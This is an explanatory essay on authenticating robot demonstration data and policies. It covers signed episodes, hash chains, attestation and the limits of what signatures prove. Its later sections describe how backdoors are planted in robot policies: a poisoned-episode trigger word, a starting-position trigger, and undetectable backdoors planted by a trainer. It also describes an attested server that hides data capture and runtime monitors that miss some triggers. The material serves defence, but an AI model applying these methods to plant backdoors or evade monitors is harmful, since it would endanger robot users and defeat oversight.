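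Screens also leave traces in a picture. Their grid of coloured dots can interfere with the sensor's grid and produce ripples called moiré, and their refresh cycle can cause dark bands. A forger can avoid many of these traces by adjusting the shutter speed, blurring the picture slightly or photographing a high-quality print. A signed record of the focusing distance would help with some scenes, because a camera focused at 50 cm can't take a sharp picture of a distant building. The record would be less useful for a robot's workbench, which might really be 50 cm away.

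A laboratory can also send each contributor a random number and ask her to write it on a card and place the card next to the cube before recording. This excludes videos made before the laboratory chose the number. A contributor with video-generation software could still add the card to a fake, so the laboratory would have to allow only a short time between sending the number and the recording, which would inconvenience honest contributors.

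A forger can defeat each of these signals with enough effort. Robot footage is often harder to fake than a press photograph, though, because many arms carry a camera near the gripper while a second camera films the whole scene from a fixed position. To fake both views, a forger needs two screens showing the same invented scene from different angles, and the picture for the gripper camera has to change correctly as the arm moves. The pictures also have to agree with the arm's joint readings, which a camera cannot sign.

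## Signing a whole robot demonstration

Only the robot arm could sign its joint readings. An episode also contains commands, an instruction and often a success label. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, points out that video can show how an object moved without showing the force or command that moved it. A policy learns to output commands, so an attacker could change what the robot learns by altering the recorded commands, without touching any signed picture.

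### Who could sign each part

The robot in *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) is typical. It has two arms and three cameras, one on its head and one on each wrist. The researchers recorded 1280 by 720 pixel images, along with six joint angles and the gripper's opening for each arm, 30 times a second. They saved the data in LeRobot's version 3 format. In one task, the robot presses four coloured buttons in the order given by the instruction.

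| Part of the episode | Who could sign it | What the signature would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each video stream | the camera | this sensor recorded these pictures in this order |
| Joint and force readings | the arm's controller | the arm's sensors reported these values |
| Commanded actions | the arm's controller | the arm received these commands |
| Shared clock | the device that sets the time for the others | the clocks differed by at most this much |
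| Calibration | whoever calibrated the robot | these numbers fitted the robot on that day |
| Instruction | the operator | the operator claims that this sentence describes the task |
| Success label | the operator or a reviewer | this person judged that the attempt succeeded |

When an operator controls the robot with a leader arm, the recorded action is normally the leader's position, so the leader's controller could sign it too. If only the recording computer signs the actions, the signature shows what the computer wrote to the file, which may differ from what the follower arm received.

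Clock errors are easy to overlook. If one camera's timestamps are off by 0.1 seconds and the gripper is moving at 30 cm per second, the image shows the gripper 3 cm from the position given by the joint readings, even though every image and reading is genuine. Similarly, a technician's signature on the calibration stays valid after somebody bumps a camera, though the calibration may no longer be correct.

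The last two signatures in the table only record a person's opinion, a limit that *AuthGuard-R* (2026) also notes for signed robot missions.

Few robots could produce these signatures today. The hobby motors in many LeRobot arms have no protected place to store a key, so a computer controlled by the contributor would have to sign instead.

### What exists for robots

Many robots use ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, to pass readings and commands between programs. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng et al., 2026) explains that the ROS 2 security extension, Secure ROS 2, authenticates the programs, controls what each may access, and encrypts their messages. This protects a joint reading until the recording program decrypts the message and saves it, so someone who later downloads the dataset has nothing to check. *AuthROS* (2022) also noted that ROS 2 lacked the logging and data-tagging parts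 of the security standard it builds on.

Tamper-evident logs come closer to what a dataset needs. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes a log of changes in a robot's surroundings, such as an object moving from a countertop into a cabinet. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Li tested the log on 103 simulated recordings of a Unitree G1 humanoid and detected all 412 deliberately corrupted entries. With the hashes and other additions, the log took up 1.72% more storage than a plain log.

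Like checksums on a compromised hub, the chain can't reveal tampering if an attacker replaces everything at once, unless the recipient has a trusted copy of the last hash or a signature on it, as Li notes. The prototype is also slow, because it rechecks the whole log before adding each entry. Adding 500 entries took 52 seconds, and the time grows with the square of the number of entries, so the 6,000 readings that a 100 Hz arm produces in a minute would take about two hours. A program that stores the last hash can add an entry immediately, without rechecking the log.

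*Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) is the closest published design. An unfinished draft with the same title, by Caiazza, Cortesi and colleagues, describes a recording program that runs in a TEE on the robot and keeps a separate hash chain for each message stream. The program periodically signs the latest hash and its position in the chain, the robot adds its own signature, and other machines store both in a shared ledger. Adding false entries requires both keys, and the robot's owner can't quietly delete old entries because others hold the hashes.

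This recorder was meant mainly for investigating accidents and fraud, although White and Caiazza (2019) list collecting datasets among the uses of similar recorders in cars and aircraft. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for another flight recorder, which logs sensor data, actuator data and control decisions.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers finished datasets. An MP4 video can contain its own manifest, but a table of joint readings can't, so C2PA suggests a sidecar, a separate manifest file that points to the table. A top-level manifest can then list the hash of every file. C2PA recognises that an attacker can poison a model by changing the pictures, the annotations or the order of the training data. It goes too far in claiming that a model trained on protected data and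 software can make "secure predictions", because a manifest also protects episodes that were poisoned before signing.

The vendor Robotin Network plans device identity attestation, encrypted recording on the robot and tamper-resistant logs for future household robots, but its *Authentication for Autonomous Household Robot Data (Future Plan)* gives no date or technical design.

### A signed episode, step by step

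Nobody appears to have published a format that binds together the video, movements, instruction and success label of a robot demonstration. The following untested sketch combines the methods above.

1. *Registration.* The laboratory records the public keys of the contributor's cameras and arm controller, along with their manufacturers' certificates. According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, an authenticated device identity can tie later evidence to one particular machine.
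2. *Start.* The laboratory issues a random episode number, $E$, and the recording program passes it to every device.
3. *Hash chains.* Each device numbers its records with a counter that never goes back, even between episodes. For a picture or reading $x_i$ taken $t_i$ seconds after the start, device $k$ computes

$$h_i = H\big(h_{i-1} \,\|\, E \,\|\, k \,\|\, i \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, H(x_i)\big).$$

4. *Device signatures.* Once a second, each device signs its latest $h_i$.
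5. *Binding signature.* At the end, the recording program lists every device with its first and last counter values and its final hash. It adds the measured clock differences and the hash of the signed calibration file, then signs the list. Ideally this program runs in a TEE.
6. *Human signature.* The operator watches the recording, then signs the instruction, the success label and the hash of the list.

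The counters reveal missing records. The episode number stops a contributor from combining the wrist video from one episode with the joint readings from another, and the list stops him from leaving out a camera that recorded unfavorable footage. If a reviewer later disagrees with the success label, she can sign a second statement about the same list without changing the operator's statement.

### How many signatures?

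Suppose a robot has three cameras that each take 30 pictures a second and one arm that records its joint readings, forces and latest command 100 times a second. One minute produces 5,400 pictures and 6,000 arm records, or 11,400 records in total. The table compares signing every record with signing once a second, and both columns include the two signatures at the end.

| For a one-minute episode | Every record signed | Each device signs once a second |
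|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 11,402 | 242 |
| Size at 64 bytes each | 730 kilobytes | 15 kilobytes |
| Size at 2,420 bytes each | 27.6 megabytes | 0.6 megabytes |

Common signature methods produce 64-byte signatures. Signatures are larger with the smallest version of ML-DSA, a standard method designed to withstand quantum computers. With either type, counters and timestamps add 182 kilobytes, at 8 bytes each. The hashes need no storage because the recipient can recompute them. If each camera's compressed video takes 2 megabits a second, the three videos total 45 megabytes, so storage isn't an obstacle with 64-byte signatures.

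The bigger problem is that a device may be too slow to sign every record separately. *Aegon* (2026), a design for signed receipts on phones, sets targets of under 100 milliseconds for a signature from Android's separate security chip and under 20 milliseconds from its standard key store. These figures are targets, not measurements. The arm produces a record every 10 milliseconds and each camera a picture every 33, so a device that took 20 milliseconds per signature could keep up with one camera but not with the arm. Making one signature for each second of data leaves plenty of time, and if the power fails, the contributor is left with at most one second of unsigned data.

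Batching helps even more on larger robots. The robot in *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) has four cameras that produce seven image and depth streams, an arm that reports 1,000 times a second and a hand that reports 333 times a second. If the image streams run at 30 Hz, these devices produce 92,580 records a minute, not counting the robot's laser scanner and touch sensors. With batching, they would need only 360 signatures a minute.

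### Trying to cheat

The simplest attack is to keep the genuine pictures and change the instruction. In the button task, the table holds several objects the robot could legitimately act on, and only the instruction identifies the right one. If an intruder at the hub changes "red → green → blue → red" to another order, the operator's signature no longer verifies. The signature still verifies if the operator herself signed the wrong order, so somebody has to watch the video to catch that mistake.

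The poisoner in the laboratory's example could therefore still add his odd word. The arm's signatures would stop him from editing the recorded actions, so he would have to stage the fixed posture with a real arm. The staged episodes would pass every check, and recording five one-minute episodes would take him about five minutes.

Simulated data fails verification because no registered device signed it. Simulations are still useful for training, so the format should let people sign them as simulations. *Physical AI* notes that a simulated recording can contain exact actions without showing how the real world would respond to them.

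A forger who films screens would also need a real arm to repeat the movements in empty air. The force readings would then be wrong, because they would lack the roughly 0.8 newton-metres of torque that a 200-gram cube adds when held 40 cm from the shoulder joint. The forger could put a real weight in the gripper, but that would take most of the work of recording a real demonstration. A separate record of the robot's position would make forgery harder still. The Robot Data Factory, for instance, makes one with an optical tracking system.

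Readings falsified before signing still verify, so Shen and colleagues want a trusted element at the sensor to sign each reading together with a counter. In the sketch, the arm's controller should therefore hold the key rather than the recording computer.

People also edit episodes for legitimate reasons. *Beyond Linear Decodability*, for example, cuts long recordings into clips that each contain one stage of the task. If a clip runs from the end of second 10 to the end of second 15, the recipient needs the signed hashes from those two moments and can recompute the chain between them. The compressed video must also allow a cut at those moments, because most compressed frames record only changes from earlier ones. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) solves a similar problem for photographs by signing each block of a picture together with its position, so the signature remains valid after cropping.

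The operator's signature is harder to apply to the clip, because she signed an instruction to press four buttons and the clip shows only one being pressed. Whoever cuts the recording has to write "press the green button" and sign that as a new claim about the clip.

Resizing is worse, because it breaks the cameras' chains completely. The arm's chain stays valid.

### Allowing a video to be resized

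The simplest solution is to keep the signed original and let recipients repeat the resizing. The storage needed depends on whether the camera signs uncompressed or compressed video. An uncompressed 720p picture is about 1.4 megabytes in a common format, so 500 one-minute episodes from three cameras would need about 3.7 terabytes. If the camera compresses the video to 2 megabits a second before signing, the same episodes need about 23 gigabytes. Recipients then have to trust the camera's compression as well as its sensor, which seems like little extra to trust. They should also allow for small differences between decoders.

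Another option is to have trusted programs make the changes. *Vronicle* (Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2021) does this for video from phones. A decoder, an encoder and each editing step run in separate TEEs on a server. Each one checks the signature on its input, makes its change and signs the output. The final record lists the programs and their settings in order, the frame rate and the number of frames. The frame rate matters because people have slowed down genuine videos to mislead viewers. In a robot dataset, changing it would also misalign the images with the joint readings.

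Vronicle took about 44 seconds to upload and process a 10-second 720p video with six editing steps. Processing took about three times as long as in a single unprotected program. The recipient doesn't need the original video but has to trust the makers of the TEEs. Vronicle's threat model excludes physical and side-channel attacks.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for trusted editing hardware. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Eva*, the person who edits a video computes a proof that the published version comes from applying the stated edits and compression to a signed original. The proof is only 448 bytes and reveals nothing else about the original. Computing it for one minute of 720p video took about 2.5 hours on a desktop computer. PhotoProof, an earlier system for still images, needed 11 minutes for one 128-by-128-pixel image in the comparison by Vronicle's developers.

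The laboratory's 500 episodes contain 1,500 minutes of video from three cameras:

| Method | Whom the recipient has to trust, besides the camera | Time on one machine | Recipient sees the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signed original | nobody | an ordinary conversion | yes |
| Vronicle | makers of the TEEs | about 4.6 days | no |
| Eva | nobody, if the cryptography is sound | about 156 days | no |

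The Vronicle figure is based on all six editing steps, so resizing alone should take less time. The 20 contributors could also divide the proofs, which would take each contributor about eight days. *zk-Cinema* (Frolov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes faster ways to prove common edits, but describes its system's performance only as "competitive" with earlier work.

A signed watermark is an alternative that needs fewer resources but gives a weaker guarantee. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) hides a signed message in the video frames and is designed so that the message survives compression and resizing. Finding the message shows that the key's holder marked the video, but it doesn't show that every detail is unchanged. A failed check isn't evidence of forgery, since heavy compression can destroy the mark.

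For public robot data, keeping compressed originals is the best choice. It needs no special hardware, and a laboratory can check a few episodes at random instead of all 500. The other methods are worth using mainly when the original shows something the contributor doesn't want to share.

### Homes and operators

Robot data often shows private details. A contributor may want to blur her child's face in a kitchen video before uploading it, and publishing the original as well would reveal the face. Even a signed record of the edit can expose what she removed. Zhang and colleagues point out that C2PA metadata may include a thumbnail of the original image.

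In the sketch, she can remove pictures without breaking the chain, because each link contains only a picture's hash. If her child walks through the scene, she can delete those seconds of video and leave the hashes. A stranger can't recover a noisy camera picture from its hash. A short instruction is much easier to guess, so an operator who wants to withhold it should add a secret random number before hashing, as in Meiklejohn and colleagues' commitment.

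The device keys are a greater risk because, as with Apple's sensors, a visible key would link all the videos from one home, even those uploaded under different names. Vronicle creates a new key for each recording, though users still have to trust the manufacturer not to keep a list of which camera made which key. In the Black Block Recorder, each log starts from a random number, so outsiders can't match logs that begin with the same content. The published positions in the chain can still reveal how often the robot records.

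Paid operators also have reason to worry about being ranked against their colleagues. An employer could do this using the counters, which record how many attempts each operator discarded, and the success labels, which record how many failed. If the dataset is public, a future employer could do the same.

The laboratory still needs some way to link episodes so that it can trace the rest of a poisoner's contributions. As a sensible compromise, it could check each device once, certify a new key for that device for every dataset, and keep private the list matching keys to devices. It would publish only times counted from the start of each episode and counters that restart with every dataset. Outsiders could then check the signatures without learning whose kitchen was recorded. Thieves might target the private list, so the laboratory should delete entries once nobody uses the policies trained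 on that data.

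## What a valid signature shows about behaviour

Suppose every check in the laboratory's example succeeds. The contributors' signatures are valid, the training record matches the files, and the robot reports that it loaded the right policy. Its owner may conclude that the robot is safe to switch on. To get from the valid signatures to that conclusion, she needs four premises:

1. *Bytes.* The files are the ones the signer signed.
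2. *Signer.* The signer is the party she expects, and is honest.
3. *Contents.* An honest signer knows what the data or weights contain.
4. *Behaviour.* Weights with known contents behave acceptably in new surroundings.

The argument fails if any premise is false, so in the worst case the premises' chances of error add up. Suppose she puts the chance of error at 0.001% for the bytes, 2% for the signer, 10% for the contents and 30% for the behaviour. With these invented numbers, the argument could fail up to 42% of the time, and stronger cryptography could remove only the 0.001%. *AuthGuard-R* makes a similar distinction for signed robot missions. Its security proofs cover the chance that somebody forges a signature, while errors of perception or localisation need separate measurements.

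### The bytes and the signer

Hashes and signatures give strong evidence that a file's bytes have not changed since it was signed. The remaining problems are files that were never signed, files converted after signing, and files swapped between checking and loading. Engineers know how to deal with most of these problems.

Certificates and transparency logs help to show that the signer is the expected party, unless somebody has stolen a key or an account, but no mechanism measures the signer's honesty. A TEE lets the owner rely less on a trainer's honesty, but she then depends on other people. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to research funding decisions, the strength of the evidence depends on the TEE's design, an up-to-date list of reference values, and trust in the hardware vendor.

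### Three poisoned episodes among 323

An honest laboratory can sign a policy without knowing that it contains a backdoor. Bühler and Schutera measured how few poisoned episodes it takes to plant one. They fine-tuned smolVLA, a small open VLA, to pick up a blue Lego brick and place it on a black square, using a cheap arm called the SO-101. An operator recorded 400 episodes of 15 seconds each, of which 320 were used for training.

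They then trained three versions of the policy, adding zero, one or three poisoned episodes. The poisoned episodes were altered copies of genuine ones, with the trigger word "!Imperio" at the front of the instruction. Each version made 120 attempts on the real arm, 30 with an ordinary instruction and 90 with the trigger word at the front, in the middle or at the end. An attempt succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

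| Poisoned episodes | Share of the training data | Success, ordinary instruction | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 320 | 0% | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 of 321 | 0.3% | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 of 323 | 0.9% | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the trigger word sent the arm to one fixed posture. With only one, the arm still moved plausibly towards its goal but rarely finished the task, which a user could easily mistake for ordinary poor performance. The trigger word worked in every position, although it appeared only at the front in the training data.

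The odd word also hurt the performance of the clean policy, which succeeded in 25 of 90 attempts, so the single poisoned episode explains only the drop from 25 successes to 6, not the whole drop from 50%. The claim that poisoning leaves normal behaviour intact rests on only 30 attempts per version. If 15 of 30 succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. However, all three versions predicted the operator's movements about equally well on 80 recorded episodes kept out of training, which supports the claim.

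The study covered one task, one model, one arm, one trigger word and one kind of sabotage, and it used a small dataset. LeRobot's community collection held about 22,900 episodes when Bühler and Schutera wrote, and 1% of that is about 230. They cite a study of language models in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough for models of very different sizes. Nobody knows yet whether poisoning a robot policy takes a fixed share of the dataset or a roughly fixed number of episodes.

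All three poisoned episodes could have carried valid contributor signatures, because the contributor could have altered them before signing. If the arm itself had signed the episodes, he could still have poisoned them by staging the posture. The laboratory's signature on the finished policy would also be valid, and the laboratory would have signed in good faith.

Signing therefore doesn't support the premise about contents, but inspecting the data can. A script that lists rare words would easily find "!Imperio", though a common word used as a trigger would be harder to find. *TMT* (2026) tests a backdoor detection method against an attack triggered by the word "carefully" together with a red dot in the picture.

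### A starting position as the trigger

Checking the instructions doesn't help if the trigger isn't in them. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the robot arm's starting position as the trigger. The policy failed when the joints started at slightly unusual angles, even though no word or object looked out of place. They tested five policies on five real tasks with the same type of arm, making 100 attempts at each task. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 89.5% to 98.3% of attempts. From the normal starting position, the poisoned policies completed 78.6% to 97.1% of tasks, usually a few percentage points less than clean ones.

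These figures may overstate the attack's effect, because Guo and colleagues count any failed task as a success for the attack, and one of the clean policies already failed about a fifth of the time. The attacker also has to set the arm's position, so Guo and colleagues imagine the attacker as a maintenance technician. The 10% poisoning rate is more than ten times the share of poisoned data that stopped smolVLA.

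Guo and colleagues also suggest a benign use for such a trigger. A dataset's owner could add one as a watermark and later test whether somebody had trained a policy on the data. In their tests, the method identified the correct starting position from a set of candidates 97.3% of the time. But the owner would knowingly be signing and distributing a dataset with a backdoor, and anyone who discovered the starting position could use it.

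### Backdoors planted by the trainer

Contributors can influence a policy only through their data, but a trainer also controls the training program, its random numbers and the finished weights, and so can hide a backdoor much better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company can later sell loan applicants a tiny change to their applications, such as a few cents' difference in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

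They give two kinds of construction, which rest on different assumptions:

| | Hidden signature check | Dishonest random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient can examine | only the model's answers | the weights and the training data |
| Which models | any classifier | two simple types, one of them a network with a single hidden layer |
| Assumption | nobody can forge a digital signature | certain problems, such as some about lattices (regular grids of points), are too hard to solve |

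In the first construction, the backdoor is a hidden check in the model that accepts only inputs the trainer has marked with a private key. The check relies on the same mathematics as the signature on the policy. Someone without the key can't, with any practical amount of computing, find even one input on which the model behaves differently from the clean original.

The second matters more for training records. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. A provenance attestation would correctly list the dataset, code and weights, but even a recipient who had all three couldn't tell the model from a clean one.

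As a remedy, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the recipient can supply the random numbers, or several parties can generate them together, provided that the trainer also proves that training followed the agreed procedure. In the laboratory's record, someone other than the laboratory would choose the seed, and a TEE could attest that the training program used it. This works when the trainer only provides computing power, but it's much harder when the recipient also relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the method.

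The proofs don't cover VLAs, which are far more complex than the models in the second construction. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open which other training methods allow such backdoors. Their result rules out any general promise that a good enough test will find every backdoor, but it doesn't show that anyone can plant an undetectable one in a robot policy.

Defenders are in a better position against backdoors that enter only through poisoned data. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a poisoned model has to learn which inputs are triggers. If the attacker's examples are enough to teach it that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by training another model in the same way. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion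 parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to recover.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which the weights alone don't provide. In the invented laboratory example, one contributor poisoned 5 of the 500 episodes, and the laboratory can't use Kaneko's result until somebody finds those 5. It could then use them to work out what triggers the backdoor, including variations that the contributor never recorded.

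### Which program ran, and what it does

Ordinary software has the same gap between origin and behaviour. Remote attestation identifies a program by its hash, but Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) wrote in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that "Cryptography is good at certifying entities -- it is not suitable for certifying behavior." They argued that people who ask for an attestation rarely care about the hash itself. These people want to know whether the program follows some rule, and they infer that it does because they trust its vendor.

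Hashes also make poor labels for behaviour because harmless updates change them. If users can install any combination of ten independent patches, a verifier has to recognise 1,024 versions of one program. The same problem arises when customers compile a policy for different robots.

Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting directly that a program follows a rule. A trusted virtual machine, a program that runs other programs under its control, would check or enforce a rule such as "opens no unapproved network connections" and sign a statement that it had done so. The verifier would still identify the virtual machine by its hash, but would no longer need to recognise every program that runs inside it.

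A robot maker could adapt this idea by placing a small trusted program between the policy and the motors. The program could block any command that moves the gripper faster than 25 cm per second or into a forbidden area, and sign a record of the limits it enforced. These limits would apply to a poisoned policy as much as to a clean one. But the program could enforce only rules that it can check with the numbers it has, so it couldn't check whether the arm was handing somebody the right medicine.

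Husain and Nguyen tested how much an attested program can hide. They ran two image-processing servers on their own computer, with simulated attestation and a simulated transparency log. The servers' programs had different hashes, and the log listed both as approved. A client sent 27 photographs to each server, accepted both attestations, and got back identical JPEGs. When the researchers removed one program from the log, the client rejected that program, which confirmed that the log check worked.

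That program had also secretly stored about 48 kilobytes per photograph. It fed a 64-by-64-pixel copy of the picture into a small neural network, carried out one training step, and stored the adjustments the step would make to one unit of the network. For this type of network, each adjustment is a pixel's value multiplied by a common factor $g$, which the program also stored. If two pixels had the values 0.2 and 0.5 and $g$ was 3, it stored 0.6, 1.5 and 3. Anyone can recover the pixel values by dividing by 3. The recovered copies matched the originals almost exactly.

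The experiment proves that a system can have a valid attestation, a public log and identical outputs and still have hidden behaviour. A household robot that sends its camera pictures to an attested policy server could receive the right actions while the server kept pictures of the home. The experiment doesn't show that Apple's cloud has such hidden behaviour, and Husain and Nguyen don't claim that it does. They recovered only small copies, under conditions they chose to make recovery easy.

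A programmer could have found the difference by reading the two servers' source code. A policy's source code is much less informative, because most of the policy's behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody can read like code.

### Failures with no attacker

A policy may behave badly in new surroundings even if the laboratory has watched every episode, chosen every random number fairly and found no poisoned data. No signing mechanism provides evidence that the policy will behave well there.

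The clean policies in the two poisoning studies show this. Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned policy failed about half the time on the bench where they had recorded its training data. They attribute the failures to the time limit, the random position of the brick, the limited training, and small movements of the cameras and motors. Even without an attack, one unfamiliar word in the instruction cut the policy's success rate to 27.8%.

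In Guo and colleagues' tests, an unpoisoned smolVLA succeeded in 91% of attempts at a similar task with the same type of arm. The two groups used different objects and training data, so both figures could be right. A buyer who saw only "smolVLA, pick and place, 91%" could still be badly disappointed.

If a customer moves the camera to the other side of her bench, a policy may act differently even though none of the signed files have changed. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes how a VLA may choose different actions for the same arm and objects when the camera films them from another angle. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) uses repositioned and hand-held cameras to test a model designed for this problem.

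Whether a failure is acceptable depends on the job. A robot that attempts 100 tasks a day and succeeds at 91% of them fails nine times a day. That may be tolerable if each failure is a missed Lego brick, but not if it is a dropped pan of hot oil.

### Watching the policy while it runs

The defence in *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is meant to catch backdoors as they activate, because users can't audit how somebody else made a VLA. It looks for a small part of the image that has an unusual influence on the policy and covers it. This reduced the success of attacks with visual triggers, but it isn't designed for triggers such as an odd word or an odd starting position.

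*TMT* instead learns the pattern of the policy's internal calculations during runs without a trigger and raises an alarm when they deviate from it. Its developers trained it on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others, against three published attacks. It detected 100%, 83.4% and 73.6% of the triggered runs, respectively, with false alarms in 0.57%, 8.57% and 0% of the normal ones. On a real robot arm, it detected every triggered run without a false alarm.

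These results are promising, especially because the detector had never seen the test tasks. But the paper calls the comparison post hoc, so the detector could do worse in a fresh test. At the highest false-alarm rate, a robot doing 100 tasks a day would stop needlessly about nine times. At the lowest detection rate, the detector would miss about one triggered run in four. An alarm may also come too late if the backdoor makes the robot drop a knife.

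### What signing still contributes

Signatures keep some attackers out, even though they shouldn't be expected to test a policy. An intruder at the hub can't alter signed episodes without detection, so he has to steal a key or become a contributor. How much this helps depends on who may contribute. An outsider faces a serious obstacle if a company accepts data only from its own 20 operators, but on a public hub he can quickly open an account.

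Signatures also make contributors accountable and, together with signed training records, speed up a recall. Bühler and Schutera conclude that the provenance of robot data should be a first-class concern. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since a signature wouldn't have stopped any of their three episodes. They also call for tools that audit the data itself.

Knowing who supplied each episode also makes inspection faster. If 15 of the laboratory's 20 contributors are long-standing partners, the staff can start with the 125 episodes from the other five, although the poisoner might be one of the partners. At one minute per episode, checking those 125 takes about two hours, compared with more than eight for the whole dataset.

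The best argument for signing comes from Goldwasser and colleagues' result. If no practical test can rule out a backdoor planted by the trainer, the recipient has to judge a checkpoint partly by who trained it, and a signature is a good way to establish that.

### Signing the result of a test

The owner could also ask for a signed test result, which at least concerns what the policy does. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to produce such results for language models when the model's owner and the evaluator don't trust each other:

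1. Both parties check that a TEE is running the agreed software. One then sends it the encrypted model and the other the encrypted test.
2. The TEE hashes the model, the test program and the test data, and runs the test.
3. It signs a statement that links the three hashes to the score and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
4. When somebody later uses the model, another TEE checks that it has the same hash and signs each answer together with the test result.

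The evaluator never sees the weights, and the model's owner can't train on the test questions. If the model has to be quantised before evaluation, a trusted execution environment (TEE) also quantises it and signs the hashes of the original and quantised versions.

The prototype tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Running 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on similar hardware without protection, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected graphics processors could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The 4-bit model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on the graphics processor. A test result for one version of a model is therefore a poor guide to another version, which matters for robots that run compiled policies.

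Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use their method after an accident to prove that the model in the car had passed its audit. They didn't test it on a vehicle or a robot. A TEE could run a simulated robot test in much the same way, but it can't verify that a real brick reached the real square. To show that, the record also needs signed camera footage or a witness's statement.

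A useful signed result for a robot would have to bind at least four things:

| What to bind | What it should include | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | every file the robot loads, including compiled engines and scaling numbers | the owner runs a version that nobody tested |
| Robot | arm, gripper, cameras and their positions, calibration, control software | the result comes from a different set-up |
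| Test set | instructions, objects, positions, time limit, number of attempts | the tester chooses easy cases |
| Evaluator | who scored the attempts, by what rule, and who paid for the test | the laboratory marks its own work |

Suppose that, according to such a record, policy A placed the brick correctly in 51 of 60 attempts. If the attempts are representative, the true success rate is probably between 74% and 92%.

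The evaluator should also publish the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise a laboratory can run the test repeatedly and sign only the best result. A policy that succeeds half the time has about a 6% chance of reaching 14 successes in 20 attempts. If the laboratory runs ten such batches, the chance that at least one reaches 14 is about 45%. The signatures on that batch would be valid, since every attempt in it took place. A signed log entry at the start of each batch would reveal the nine that the laboratory didn't report.

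Even a complete and honest record wouldn't have exposed the smolVLA backdoor, unless one of the test instructions happened to contain the trigger.

Rare accidents are also hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that a robot causes fewer than one accident in 1,000 tasks, an evaluator has to watch about 3,000 attempts without an accident. At one minute each, that takes 50 hours. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test, so an owner who moves a camera needs to run new attempts on her own setup.
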